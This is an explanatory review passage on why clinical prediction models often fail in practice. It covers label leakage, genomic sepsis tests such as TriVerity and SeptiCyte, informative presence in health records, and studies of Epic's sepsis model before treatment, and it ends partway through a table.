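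Some inputs meet the rule but still reveal what the model is meant to predict, because they reflect what clinicians have already concluded. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of an antibiotic that a doctor has started for suspected sepsis, which it counts as a subtle leak. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out that removing notes with late timestamps does not remove every clue, because doctors often write about a decision before they formally carry it out.

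Yang and colleagues would not call the antibiotic leakage, because the prescription is in the record, a live model can read it, and using it is legitimate. They object to what developers then claim, since a model that depends on treatment may predict well but be unable to warn doctors of anything they don't already suspect. The two problems need different remedies. Filtering by storage time deals with leakage but not with clinicians' suspicions, which also show up in the tests they order.

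The size of this second problem varies between models. Yang and colleagues cite a test of an early version of Epic's sepsis model, which had an AUROC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the testers also excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than chance. A similar check on an updated version lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Yang and colleagues warn that such drops don't directly measure how much a model relies on doctors' judgment, because excluding predictions also changes which patients remain in the test.

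### How reviewers check for availability

Researchers who review prediction models can check availability with a standard tool, the Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool (PROBAST), launched in 2019. It has 20 questions in four domains: participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. The *PROBAST (prediction model risk of bias assessment tool) statement* includes this question in the predictors domain: "Are all predictors available at the time the model is intended to be used?" The domain's other two questions are whether researchers defined and measured the predictors in the same way for everyone, and whether those who assessed them were unaware of the outcome. The reviewer then rates the domain's risk of bias, meaning systematic error in the model's measured performance, as low, high or unclear.

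To judge whether a feature would be available at the bedside, a reviewer needs to know when the developers intend the model to run and when hospitals store each input. A paper may not include this information. A reviewer who finds "respiratory failure" in a list of features can't tell from the name whether it came from an admission note or from a code assigned after discharge.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the 2019 tool. It has 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it, with a predictors domain in each part. Its glossary defines "data leakage" as development data slipping into the test data, a narrower sense than the label leakage discussed here. A study can therefore be free of data leakage in that sense and still use discharge codes to predict death.

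Reviews that have used PROBAST suggest a much milder problem than Ramadan and colleagues found. Berkhout and colleagues, whose review of intensive-care models found almost none in use, applied it to 1,103 studies that developed a model and rated only 14 (1%) at high risk of bias for predictors. At first sight, this seems inconsistent with Ramadan and colleagues' figure of 40%, particularly because 562 of the studies in Berkhout and colleagues' review used MIMIC. If those studies had used same-admission codes as often as the ones Ramadan and colleagues found, about 226 of them would have done so.

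The two reviews used different samples and measures. Ramadan and colleagues took the most-cited MIMIC studies from any part of the hospital, and their 40% applies only to models that predict something within the same admission. Berkhout and colleagues covered only intensive care but included many datasets besides MIMIC. Ramadan's team checked whether a study listed ICD codes among its inputs, which is a matter of fact. Berkhout's team used a PROBAST rating, which is a judgement that covers three questions, and a reviewer might reasonably accept a code for a chronic disease.

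The unclear ratings may account for much of the remaining gap. Berkhout and colleagues rated 322 studies (29%) as unclear for predictors because the papers did not explain their methods well enough for reviewers to answer every question. All 226 hypothetical studies could be in that group. The 1% is probably the share in which reviewers could see a problem, and the share that had one may be much higher.

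*A systematic review of machine learning-based prognostic models for acute pancreatitis*, a smaller review, examined availability directly. It covered 39 models that predict how an inflamed pancreas will progress. Eight of them (21%), a share between the two earlier figures, included a predictor whose result would not be available when a doctor came to use the model.

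## Why do classifiers built on genomic data rarely reach the clinic?

Genomic features are usually missing because ordinary care rarely produces them. Every hospital ward measures blood pressure, but few patients have gene measurements on file.

How long a genomic result stays valid depends on what the laboratory measured. An inherited variant is a difference in the DNA a person was born with. It doesn't change, so one test could serve for life. A tumour mutation is a change in the DNA of cancer cells. Tumours keep mutating, so a result can be out of date by the time a cancer returns. Gene expression, meaning how active a gene is, can change within hours. *The Optimization and Biological Significance of a 29-Host-Immune-mRNA Panel* (He, Wohlford and colleagues, 2021) links one of the 29 genes in TriVerity, the infection test described earlier, to the body's daily clock.

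A model that uses gene expression needs fresh blood, taken at the right time. In *A generalizable 29-mRNA neural-network classifier for acute bacterial and viral infections*, Mayhew, Buturovic and colleagues (2020) tested a forerunner of TriVerity on intensive-care patients at Stanford. For bacterial infection, the AUROC was 0.86 overall and 0.92 among patients who had joined the study within 36 hours of admission, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Some patients who joined later had low scores despite a bacterial infection. They were already on antibiotics, so either the treatment or the passage of time could explain their scores.

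### From blood draw to model input

In a typical research study, a nurse draws blood into a tube containing a chemical that stops the RNA from breaking down. The laboratory can then freeze the tube for years. *Validation of SeptiCyte RAPID to Discriminate Sepsis from Non-Infectious Systemic Inflammation* (Balk, Esper and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a sepsis test partly on blood collected for earlier studies between 2011 and 2016. Researchers later extract the RNA from many samples and measure it all together. The research platform that He and colleagues first used for their 29 genes takes about 24 hours to return results.

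Doctors can't wait long for a sepsis test. Mayhew and colleagues note that guidelines emphasize giving antibiotics within an hour. To be useful, a test has to complete every step from sample to score in roughly that time, on a machine that ordinary staff can operate.

SeptiCyte RAPID, the test that Balk and colleagues evaluated, does this with a single-use cartridge. A technician spends about two minutes transferring 0.9 ml of the stabilized blood into it, and the machine extracts and measures the RNA and reports a score about an hour later. TriVerity is fast enough too. In *Early sepsis recognition*, a pilot study of 60 emergency patients, staff ran it within an hour.

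### Why a research measurement can't be repeated for one patient

Consistency is a problem as well as speed. Two laboratories can get different readings from the same blood because they use different machines, chemicals or staff, and one laboratory's readings can drift over time. These differences are called batch effects.

Suppose laboratory A reads a certain gene at 8 in healthy people and 10 in people with a bacterial infection, while laboratory B, using another machine, reads 10 and 12. A researcher who has all the results can subtract each laboratory's healthy average, which puts the infected patients at 2 in both places. But suppose a hospital with a third machine gets a reading of 10 from one new patient. That would suggest infection in laboratory A but health in laboratory B, and the hospital can't tell which it means without readings from healthy people on its own machine.

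Mayhew and colleagues had to solve this problem to train their classifier. They combined 1,069 samples from 18 earlier studies, which had used equipment from three manufacturers. For each study, they calculated the adjustment that made its healthy volunteers' data match those from the other studies, then applied the same adjustment to the patients' data. They used blood from another 40 healthy people to align the combined data with the machine they planned to use at Stanford. They had to do all this before they could fix the model's weights and run it on new patients.

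Mayhew and colleagues also found that a common way of testing models hides batch effects. Researchers often split their patients at random, train on one part and test on the rest. Patients from the same study then end up in both parts, so a model can do well by learning the quirks of that study. Models chosen this way did markedly worse on new studies. The drop was much smaller when the team chose models by holding out one whole study at a time for testing.

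Most published genomic classifiers have not been tested on independent data. Glaab, Rauschenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Biomarker discovery studies for patient stratification using machine learning analysis*, reviewed articles about machine learning on large sets of molecular measurements. According to the manuscript they submitted, they read 577 articles in full and rejected 251 (44%) because the samples were too small, which generally meant fewer than 50 per group. They rejected another 67 for giving too little detail about methods or validation. Of the 234 articles they kept, 81% relied entirely on internal validation, so the models may depend on one laboratory's equipment without their developers knowing.

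Developers can avoid having to correct for batch effects later by locking the assay, which means fixing the genes, chemicals, machine and formula before the final test. This can mean giving up some of the original features.

For example, TriVerity's 29 genes originally came from three scores, which researchers had found by searching public and private collections of gene-expression data. One score detected infection, one separated bacterial from viral infections, and one predicted death from sepsis. *A Multi-mRNA Host-Response Molecular Blood Test for the Diagnosis and Prognosis* describes this first list and warns that the genes might change, because nobody had yet adapted them to the chemistry of a rapid test.

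TriVerity uses a different set of genes from the one behind the 2020 results, so those results don't apply directly to it. Its cartridge has 64 wells, enough to measure 29 genes and three reference genes twice each. The developers wanted every gene to be abundant enough for the cartridge to detect and to vary at least fourfold between patients with low and high levels. Six of the original 29 failed, so the team screened 64 possible replacements and found 25 that met the requirements. From these and the 23 remaining genes, they chose a new set of 29 using machine learning and some expert judgement. The new set performed at least as well as the old one in their comparison, and they locked it.

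### Two sepsis tests that reached the market

TriVerity and SeptiCyte both moved from a slow laboratory method to a cartridge. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared both for sale.

| Test | Genes | Approximate time to result | First US clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriVerity, research version | 29 | 24 hours | None |
| TriVerity | 29 | 30 minutes | 2025 |
| SeptiCyte LAB | 4 | 8 hours | 2017 |
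| SeptiCyte RAPID | 2 | 1 hour | 2021 |

Estimates of SeptiCyte LAB's turnaround time vary. The table uses the figure from Balk and colleagues, but CAP TODAY's (2017) report on the clearance quoted the manufacturer as promising a result in as little as 4.5 hours.

SeptiCyte RAPID keeps only two of the four genes, PLAC8, which becomes more active in sepsis, and PLA2G7, which becomes less active. The machine copies each gene's RNA in repeated cycles, roughly doubling the amount each time, and counts the cycles until it can detect a signal. The more RNA there was at the start, the fewer cycles it needs. The score is a subtraction:

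SeptiScore = cycles for PLA2G7 − cycles for PLAC8

If a technician loads twice as much blood, both counts fall by about one and the score stays the same. The second gene acts as a reference for the first, so the machine can score a single patient without a batch of other samples. Dropping two genes appears to have made little difference. In 356 samples that Balk and colleagues ran on both versions, the scores had a correlation of 0.88, and the AUROCs were statistically indistinguishable.

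The manufacturer later made the sample easier to get as well. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* (2023) concerns using blood from EDTA tubes, which hospitals already use for blood counts, instead of the special RNA tube. According to *Likelihood of Blood Culture Positivity Using SeptiCyte RAPID* (2026), regulators have cleared the test for adults in the United States and Europe and for adults and children in Australia.

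Balk and colleagues tested SeptiCyte RAPID on 419 intensive-care patients and got AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85, depending on how they handled cases where the reviewing doctors disagreed. A later study, *Diagnostic accuracy of SeptiCyte® RAPID to discriminate sepsis from non-infectious critical illness* (Cantón-Bulnes, García-Garmendia and colleagues, 2026), compared the test with procalcitonin, a protein that many hospitals already measure in blood. It followed 353 patients whom seven Spanish intensive care units had admitted with a diagnosis of sepsis, which turned out to be wrong in 86 of them. The AUROC was 0.84 for SeptiCyte RAPID and 0.80 for procalcitonin, a difference that was not statistically significant.

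The doctors' own judgement also did well. On admission, before seeing the test result, they rated 216 patients as more than 70% likely to have sepsis, and 208 of those patients had it. The test put 230 patients in its highest band, and 212 of them had it. The doctors found almost as many cases with fewer than half as many false alarms (8 against 18). The comparison favours the doctors, though, because the investigators who made the final diagnosis had the same clinical information but not the SeptiCyte score.

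The test could be more useful when doctors are unsure. They put the probability of sepsis between 30% and 70% for 97 patients, and about half of these patients had it. After adjusting for procalcitonin and the doctors' rating, each extra point on the SeptiScore was associated with 1.65 times the odds of sepsis across the whole group, so the two genes carry some information that the doctors did not have.

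TriVerity's manufacturer, Inflammatix, ran a larger study to obtain clearance. Liesenfeld and colleagues report valid results for 1,222 patients with suspected infection in 22 emergency departments. The main analysis covered the 729 patients whose infection status the reviewing doctors were sure about. For bacterial infection, TriVerity had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for the white blood cell count, 0.74 for C-reactive protein (another common blood marker) and 0.71 for procalcitonin. When the analysis included the uncertain cases, TriVerity's AUROC fell to 0.76. Emergency doctors see many uncertain cases, though some of the fall may be due to mistakes in the diagnoses used to judge the test.

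TriVerity had a smaller advantage in predicting which patients would soon need intensive treatment, such as a ventilator. Its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.76 for lactate, a routine blood test. All these comparisons are with one routine marker at a time, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the machine would want to know how much TriVerity adds to a model that uses all the hospital's routine data.

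Liesenfeld and colleagues also suggest a way of reading the results that would miss many bacterial infections. TriVerity sorts patients into five bands, and they describe the lowest two, Very Low and Low, as ruling out infection. Of the 107 patients in the Very Low band for bacterial infection, 13 (12%) had one, as did 85 (48%) of the 177 in the Low band. Liesenfeld and colleagues calculate that 62 of the 103 patients who received antibiotics without having a bacterial infection were in these two bands, so the test might have spared them the drugs. But the same two bands contained 98 of the 460 patients who did have a bacterial infection. Bacterial infections were unusually common in this study, so the Low band would be more reassuring in a department that sees fewer of them.

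Both clearances came through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They do not establish that patients do better when doctors use the test. Liesenfeld and colleagues say that studies in which doctors act on the results are still needed. One such study is Inflammatix's *TriVerity™ for Improved Management of Emergency Department (ED) Patients With Suspected Infections*, a trial of 300 patients that began in November 2024. It compares patients who receive the test with earlier patients who did not, so other changes in the department could affect the result.

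### Polygenic scores for heart disease

A sepsis test has to compete with the clock, but inherited variants can be measured at any time. For common diseases, researchers usually combine many variants into a polygenic score, because each one has a tiny effect:

polygenic score = (weight₁ × copies₁) + (weight₂ × copies₂) + …

A person has zero, one or two copies of each variant. The weights come from earlier studies that compared people with and without the disease.

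*Predictive Accuracy of a Polygenic Risk Score-Enhanced Prediction Model* (Elliott, Bodinier and colleagues, 2020) tested a polygenic risk score on about 350,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. A standard formula based on risk factors such as age, smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure predicted coronary heart disease with an AUROC of 0.76. The polygenic score alone had an AUROC of 0.61, and the two together reached 0.78. In the same year, *Predictive Accuracy of a Polygenic Risk Score Compared With a Clinical Risk Score* (Mosley, Gupta and colleagues) found no significant improvement from adding a polygenic score in two American groups.

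It is tempting to conclude that the genes only repeat what cholesterol and blood pressure already show, but a rough calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose that each score follows a bell curve, with the same spread in people who develop the disease and people who don't. The AUROC then depends only on the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.76 corresponds to a distance of about 1.0, and 0.61 to about 0.4. If the two scores are independent, their distances combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

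combined distance = √(1.0² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.08

That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78, which is what Elliott and colleagues found. The polygenic score may therefore contain almost entirely new information and still add only 0.02 to the AUROC, because the ordinary risk factors are much stronger predictors.

A health service has to decide whether that gain justifies testing everyone. Family doctors often have the ordinary risk factors on file already, but few patients have a genetic result. The case for testing is stronger in young adults, whose cholesterol and blood pressure may not have risen yet, and one sample can provide scores for many diseases. But the scores tend to work less well in people whose ancestry differs from that of the mostly European participants in the original studies.

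### Cancers where sequencing is already part of care

For some cancers, doctors order genetic tests of the tumour because the result determines which drug they can use. In lung cancer, for example, certain drugs work mainly in patients whose tumours have a particular mutation. These test results are now collected routinely, so a prediction model can use them without requiring another test.

Timing is also less of a problem than in sepsis. A laboratory may take a week or more to sequence tumour tissue or blood, but doctors can often wait that long before choosing a long-term treatment. Sequencing is expensive. The laboratory magazine CLP reports that since January 2026 Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has paid $2,989.55 for each use of TruSight Oncology, an FDA-approved test that profiles tumours. A hospital could hardly spend that much on every patient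 just to improve a risk score, but it can when the result may decide a patient's treatment.

Even when hospitals sequence tumours, the results are available only for some patients and only after the laboratory reports them. A model trained on patients with sequenced tumours may not suit those whose doctors saw no reason to order sequencing. A research database can also attach a sequencing result to a patient whose treatment began before the laboratory reported it, which would be label leakage if the model is meant to run when treatment starts. Many laboratories send their findings as written reports, so a hospital may have the results but not in a form that a program can read.

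### What the tests in use have in common

The tests that reached the market all have a locked assay that can score one patient at a time, and they return a result before the doctor has to decide. The sepsis tests also use few genes. *Integration and validation of host transcript signatures* reports that a tuberculosis signature kept its high performance after researchers cut it from 51 RNA measurements to three. Tumour tests can cover hundreds of genes because nobody needs the result within the hour.

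Glaab and colleagues looked for common features among molecular tests that had reached clinical use, most of them for cancer. The developers had narrowed down their candidate measurements early, kept improving the assay and validated the results in several groups of patients. The histories of TriVerity and SeptiCyte fit this pattern, but it is weak evidence that these practices helped the tests reach the clinic, because developers of tests that failed may have done the same things.

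Someone also has to pay for the test. Inflammatix (2025) announced that Medicare would make an add-on payment for TriVerity in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. Such payments supplement what Medicare pays for a hospital admission, so they don't cover patients who go home from the emergency department. About a quarter of patients in the study by Liesenfeld and colleagues went home, and a reassuring result may be most useful for patients like these.

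Routine data are not always the better choice for developers, because sometimes they don't contain the answer. TriVerity recognized viral infections with an AUROC of 0.91, and 105 of the 113 patients in its highest viral band had a viral infection. Routine blood markers are weaker at this. Mayhew and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.27 for procalcitonin in detecting viral infection, which they call very low performance. That is a little unfair, because an AUROC below 0.5 means that low values point to a virus, and reading the marker in reverse gives 0.73. Their gene-expression classifier still did better, with an AUROC of 0.86 in the same 93 patients.

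Routine data can't replace a test for tumour mutations either. Kim and colleagues ran a model at Stanford that predicts the result of a genetic test for blood cancers. A model like this might help a doctor decide whom to test, but a doctor choosing a drug that works only against one mutation still has to order the test.

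## What goes wrong with vital signs and laboratory results that hospitals already record?

Vital signs and common blood tests avoid most of the problems that keep genomic features out of hospitals, because staff measure them anyway and the results usually reach the record within hours. But staff measure some patients more than others. A nurse checks a patient more often when something looks wrong, and a doctor orders a blood culture when they suspect an infection. The record therefore reflects the staff's concerns as well as the patient's condition, and a model can learn from either.

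This is called informative presence. Whether and when someone ordered a test carries information about the patient, whatever the result. Unlike a billing code, the order is already in the record at prediction time, so using it isn't label leakage. But the clinician who receives the prediction may be the one who placed the order.

### How an order turns into accuracy

Suppose a man on a ward becomes drowsy. His nurse starts taking his vital signs every hour instead of every six hours and calls a doctor, who suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test. The result is normal, but his record now contains a lactate test and more heart rate readings than most patients on the ward have. If past patients with such records often turned out to have sepsis, a model will raise this man's score because the measurements were taken, apart from any effect of their values.

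A hypothetical example shows how much accuracy this can produce. A hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 39 have sepsis, and doctors order a lactate test for 100 of the 1,000.

| Invented example | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate ordered | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| No lactate ordered | 9 | 891 | 900 |

A model whose only input is whether anyone ordered a lactate test would flag the 100 patients in the top row. It would have a sensitivity of 77%, a specificity of 93% and an AUROC of about 0.85 without using any patient measurements. But it would give all 100 patients the same score, so it couldn't help a doctor decide which of them have sepsis. It would also rate the nine overlooked patients as low risk because nobody suspected they had sepsis.

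Nobody would build this model on purpose, but ordinary features can carry the same information. If a patient has no lactate result, the table has a gap, which many machine-learning methods can use as a clue. If the developer fills the gaps with a typical value, the untested patients will still stand out as a large group sharing exactly that value.

Frequent measurement also distorts summaries such as the day's highest reading. Suppose two patients both have heart rates that vary around 80 beats a minute with a standard deviation of 8. If a nurse measures one patient four times in a day and the other 24 times, and the readings are independent, the highest reading will average about 88 for the first patient and 96 for the second. A model that uses the day's highest heart rate will score the second patient as sicker, although the two differ only in how often they were measured.

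### When the timing predicts more than the result

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured the strength of this signal for 272 types of laboratory test. They studied 669,452 patients whom two large Boston hospitals saw during a one-year period spanning 2005 and 2006. For each type of test a patient received that year, they picked one occasion at random. They checked whether the hospitals' records showed the patient as alive three years after the period ended.

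Whether a patient had a test at all was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 types of laboratory test (86%), after accounting for age, sex and race. For 211 of these types, patients who had the test were less likely to survive than patients who didn't. They were more likely to survive for the other 22, which included tests that doctors order at routine checkups.

Agniel and colleagues then compared how well each test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same type. It predicted survival more accurately than the result did for 118 of 174 tests (68%). Their figures for the white blood cell count, which often rises in an infection, show how this can happen.

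| White blood cell count | Alive three years later |
|---|---|
| Normal, tested at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low, tested at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high, tested at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low, at least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high, at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

A normal result at 4 am was a worse sign than an abnormal one at 4 pm because doctors rarely test healthy people in the middle of the night. Much of this arose because the study included both people in hospital and people visiting a clinic. When Agniel and colleagues accounted for the setting, the link between the hour and survival weakened but did not disappear.

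The time of a blood test can also mean opposite things in different settings. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* notes that hospitals routinely collect blood in the early morning so that results are ready for doctors' rounds. On a ward, a 4 am test may therefore be routine and an afternoon test a sign of concern. A model trained on clinic and ward data together could misinterpret test times in both settings.

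Agniel and colleagues also cite earlier work in which patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often were more likely to have a cardiac arrest. Concluding that the measurements caused the arrests would be an obvious mistake, but researchers have made subtler mistakes of the same kind. According to the same review of circadian medicine, researchers attributed a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

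How often patients are tested also affects who ends up in a dataset. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Severely ill patients, those in the fourth class of a standard scale of health before surgery, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as patients in the healthiest class. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of results will therefore build a model mostly from sick people, and it may not suit the healthier patients a hospital also wants to score.

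### Models that use only what staff did

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) excluded these measurements and used hospital charges, the itemized records behind a patient's bill. The charges include no vital signs, laboratory results or notes. They might show that a patient had two tests for heart damage and a dose of aspirin, but not what the tests found.

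The team analyzed 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Their models used charges from the first calendar day and facts known on arrival, such as age, insurance type and whether the admission was an emergency. They compared their models' AUROCs with the best published AUROCs for models that used the full record at two hospitals.

| Outcome | Charges and arrival facts | Full record |
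|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the two sets of results as close. They conclude that a model with similar performance may be relying on judgments clinicians have already made, and that a model should beat these figures before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients.

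The charges model is noticeably worse than the full-record model at predicting deaths. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranks the pair wrongly 11% of the time, compared with 5% for the full-record model. The comparison also involves different patients and hospitals, and the full-record models were tuned to each hospital. But the charges models had less data to work with. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm, the charges models had half an hour of charges, while the full-record models had 24 hours of data. The experiment shows that staff actions carry a lot of predictive information, but not how much of another model's accuracy comes from them.

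A 2026 preprint makes a closer comparison by testing both kinds of input on the same patients, using 305,732 admissions from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. A model built on patterns of test ordering predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for one built on laboratory and vital-sign values. For sepsis, the figures were 0.91 and 0.92. Models that combined both kinds of input did almost no better than those using the values alone.

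In the preprint, removing the antibiotic features lowered the ordering model's AUROC for sepsis only from 0.91 to 0.90, so most of the signal came from other features. This check matters because if researchers identify sepsis partly by antibiotic treatment, antibiotic features contain part of the label, which could make the result circular.

The values predict slightly better without the ordering features, but dropping those features would not necessarily remove the influence of staff concern, because a laboratory value exists only if someone ordered the test. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that deleting orders is not enough when suspicion also leads staff to measure vital signs more often.

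Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how such a model could mislead a doctor. The doctor suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model still shows a high risk because it has learned that patients who get this test often do badly. If the doctor then orders more tests to find out why the risk is high, the new orders may change the score again.

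### The Epic Sepsis Model before treatment

The best-known case is Epic's sepsis model. The first version, released in 2018, was a regression formula that gave each patient a score from 0 to 100. Epic developed it on pooled data from three health care organizations. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics. Doctors often start antibiotics before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, so the score could rise because treatment had already begun.

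Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published an outside test of this version in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, well below Epic's own figures. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), according to a news summary from NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model's positive predictive value was 12%, or about seven false alerts for each correct one.

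Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which they considered too imprecise. The Michigan team had used clinical criteria from two US health agencies.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. Patel and colleagues found that almost all the variation between its test results reflected real differences rather than chance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to detect among very sick patients. Differences in when doctors order tests and antibiotics could also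 contribute, but the study's summary doesn't separate the two explanations.

None of this showed whether the model could warn doctors of sepsis they didn't already suspect. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested that on 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. It treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as a sign that clinicians had recognized possible sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, this order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

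They then scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so a positive predictive value of 5% is about what the hospital would get by picking patients at random. The AUROC was 0.61 for predictions made before an order for fluids but 0.53 for predictions made before a blood culture, which doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect an infection.

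Copying doctors explains at most part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Earlier predictions are also harder because the patient is less ill and the record contains less. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, basic patient facts and past visits, with no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. More than half of the fall in Epic's model may therefore have had nothing to do with orders.

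The scoring method may also have made the result look worse. It used the highest score from each stay up to the cut-off. For patients who never had sepsis or any of these orders, that included every score until discharge. Patients treated early had only a few scores, and so fewer chances of a high one. This could help to explain an AUROC below 0.5, which would otherwise mean that patients heading for sepsis looked slightly safer than the rest.

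Even so, the practical finding stands. At this hospital, the first version gave almost no useful warning before clinicians acted.

The time at which a patient meets formal criteria for sepsis may be a poor guide to when a warning would help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used definition of sepsis. Reading a prepared case is easier than noticing one on a busy ward, so the real gap is probably shorter. But doctors could still already suspect sepsis when a model raises an alert three hours before the patient meets Sepsis-3.

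### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of one fixed formula, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists the new version's inputs as age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication administration, procedures and previous use of health care. Antibiotics could still enter through the medication data.

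*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, roughly double the old version's.

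The new version also lost less accuracy when tested only on predictions made before clinicians acted. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. For the sepsis patients the model caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. This is much better evidence of early warning than the first version had.

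These figures shouldn't be compared directly with Kamran and colleagues' 0.47, because the two studies defined sepsis differently. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, requires a culture and antibiotics as well as signs of organ damage. A patient therefore can't count as having sepsis until a doctor has suspected an infection, so moving the cut-off back to the doctor's first order may remove few predictions.

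The definition also excludes anyone with sepsis whom doctors never treated for it, a limit that Wong and colleagues acknowledge. A warning would be most valuable for these overlooked patients, but if the model had flagged one, the study would have counted the alert as false.

The new version was also sending alerts during the study. An alert could have prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which would help the patient meet the definition of sepsis and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

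Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running the new version silently on 198,494 visits to a Boston-area hospital group in 2024. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it did not fall when they counted only predictions made before an order for blood cultures or antibiotics. They conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians had recognized sepsis. But they had defined the start of Sepsis-3 as the time of the culture or antibiotics, so excluding later predictions could hardly have changed the result.

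The lactate result is more informative but harder to interpret. Counting only predictions made before the first lactate order reduced the AUROC to 0.75 but raised the positive predictive value, averaged over all levels of sensitivity, from 24% to 38%. Worse predictions alone would not normally raise that average. The cut-off probably left a group of patients in which sepsis was more common, so the lower AUROC doesn't show how much the model depends on lactate orders.

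The new version's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, so Epic advises hospitals to ignore them. Between 10% and 30% of the sepsis patients at the four health systems met the criteria within that hour and before a blood count was ready, so the model could not have given a reliable warning for them.

False alerts also remain common. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version and that more than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

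### Two questions to answer before deployment

Yang and colleagues want hospitals to know, before they deploy a model, whether the information behind its performance exists when staff most need help, and whether anyone has shown that the model still performs well when the conditions that produced this information change. Neither a leakage check nor an external validation settles these questions.

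To answer the first, they suggest choosing in advance a recorded sign that clinicians have recognized the problem, such as the first relevant test order, and evaluating only predictions made before it. Researchers should then repeat the analysis with other signs, since each has weaknesses. A hospital may order lactate tests automatically for certain patients, in which case the order doesn't show that anyone was worried. A doctor may also be worried for hours before writing anything down.

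A developer who claims that a model detects a change before staff do needs stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues give the example of a patient three days after pancreatic surgery. Reviewers would see only what was in the record by 6 am and judge whether the patient had departed from the expected recovery, without knowing what happened later. Researchers could then compare when the change became recognizable with when the model issued its alert and when clinicians first responded.

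This would work better than removing a few features for separating real early warnings from predictions that only repeat what clinicians already suspect. It would also take a lot of expert time, and Yang and colleagues present no data from trying it. Their simpler check needs only timestamps that many hospitals already have.

A model trained where doctors order lactate tests freely may do badly where they order few, even if the patients are equally ill. Some researchers therefore recommend first running the model silently, without showing clinicians its predictions, in the hospital that plans to use it.

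### When staff concern is useful information

Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat informative presence as noise, because they can learn about patients' health from it if they model it explicitly. Whether it helps depends on what the model is for.

| Use of the model | Signal from staff concern |
|---|---|
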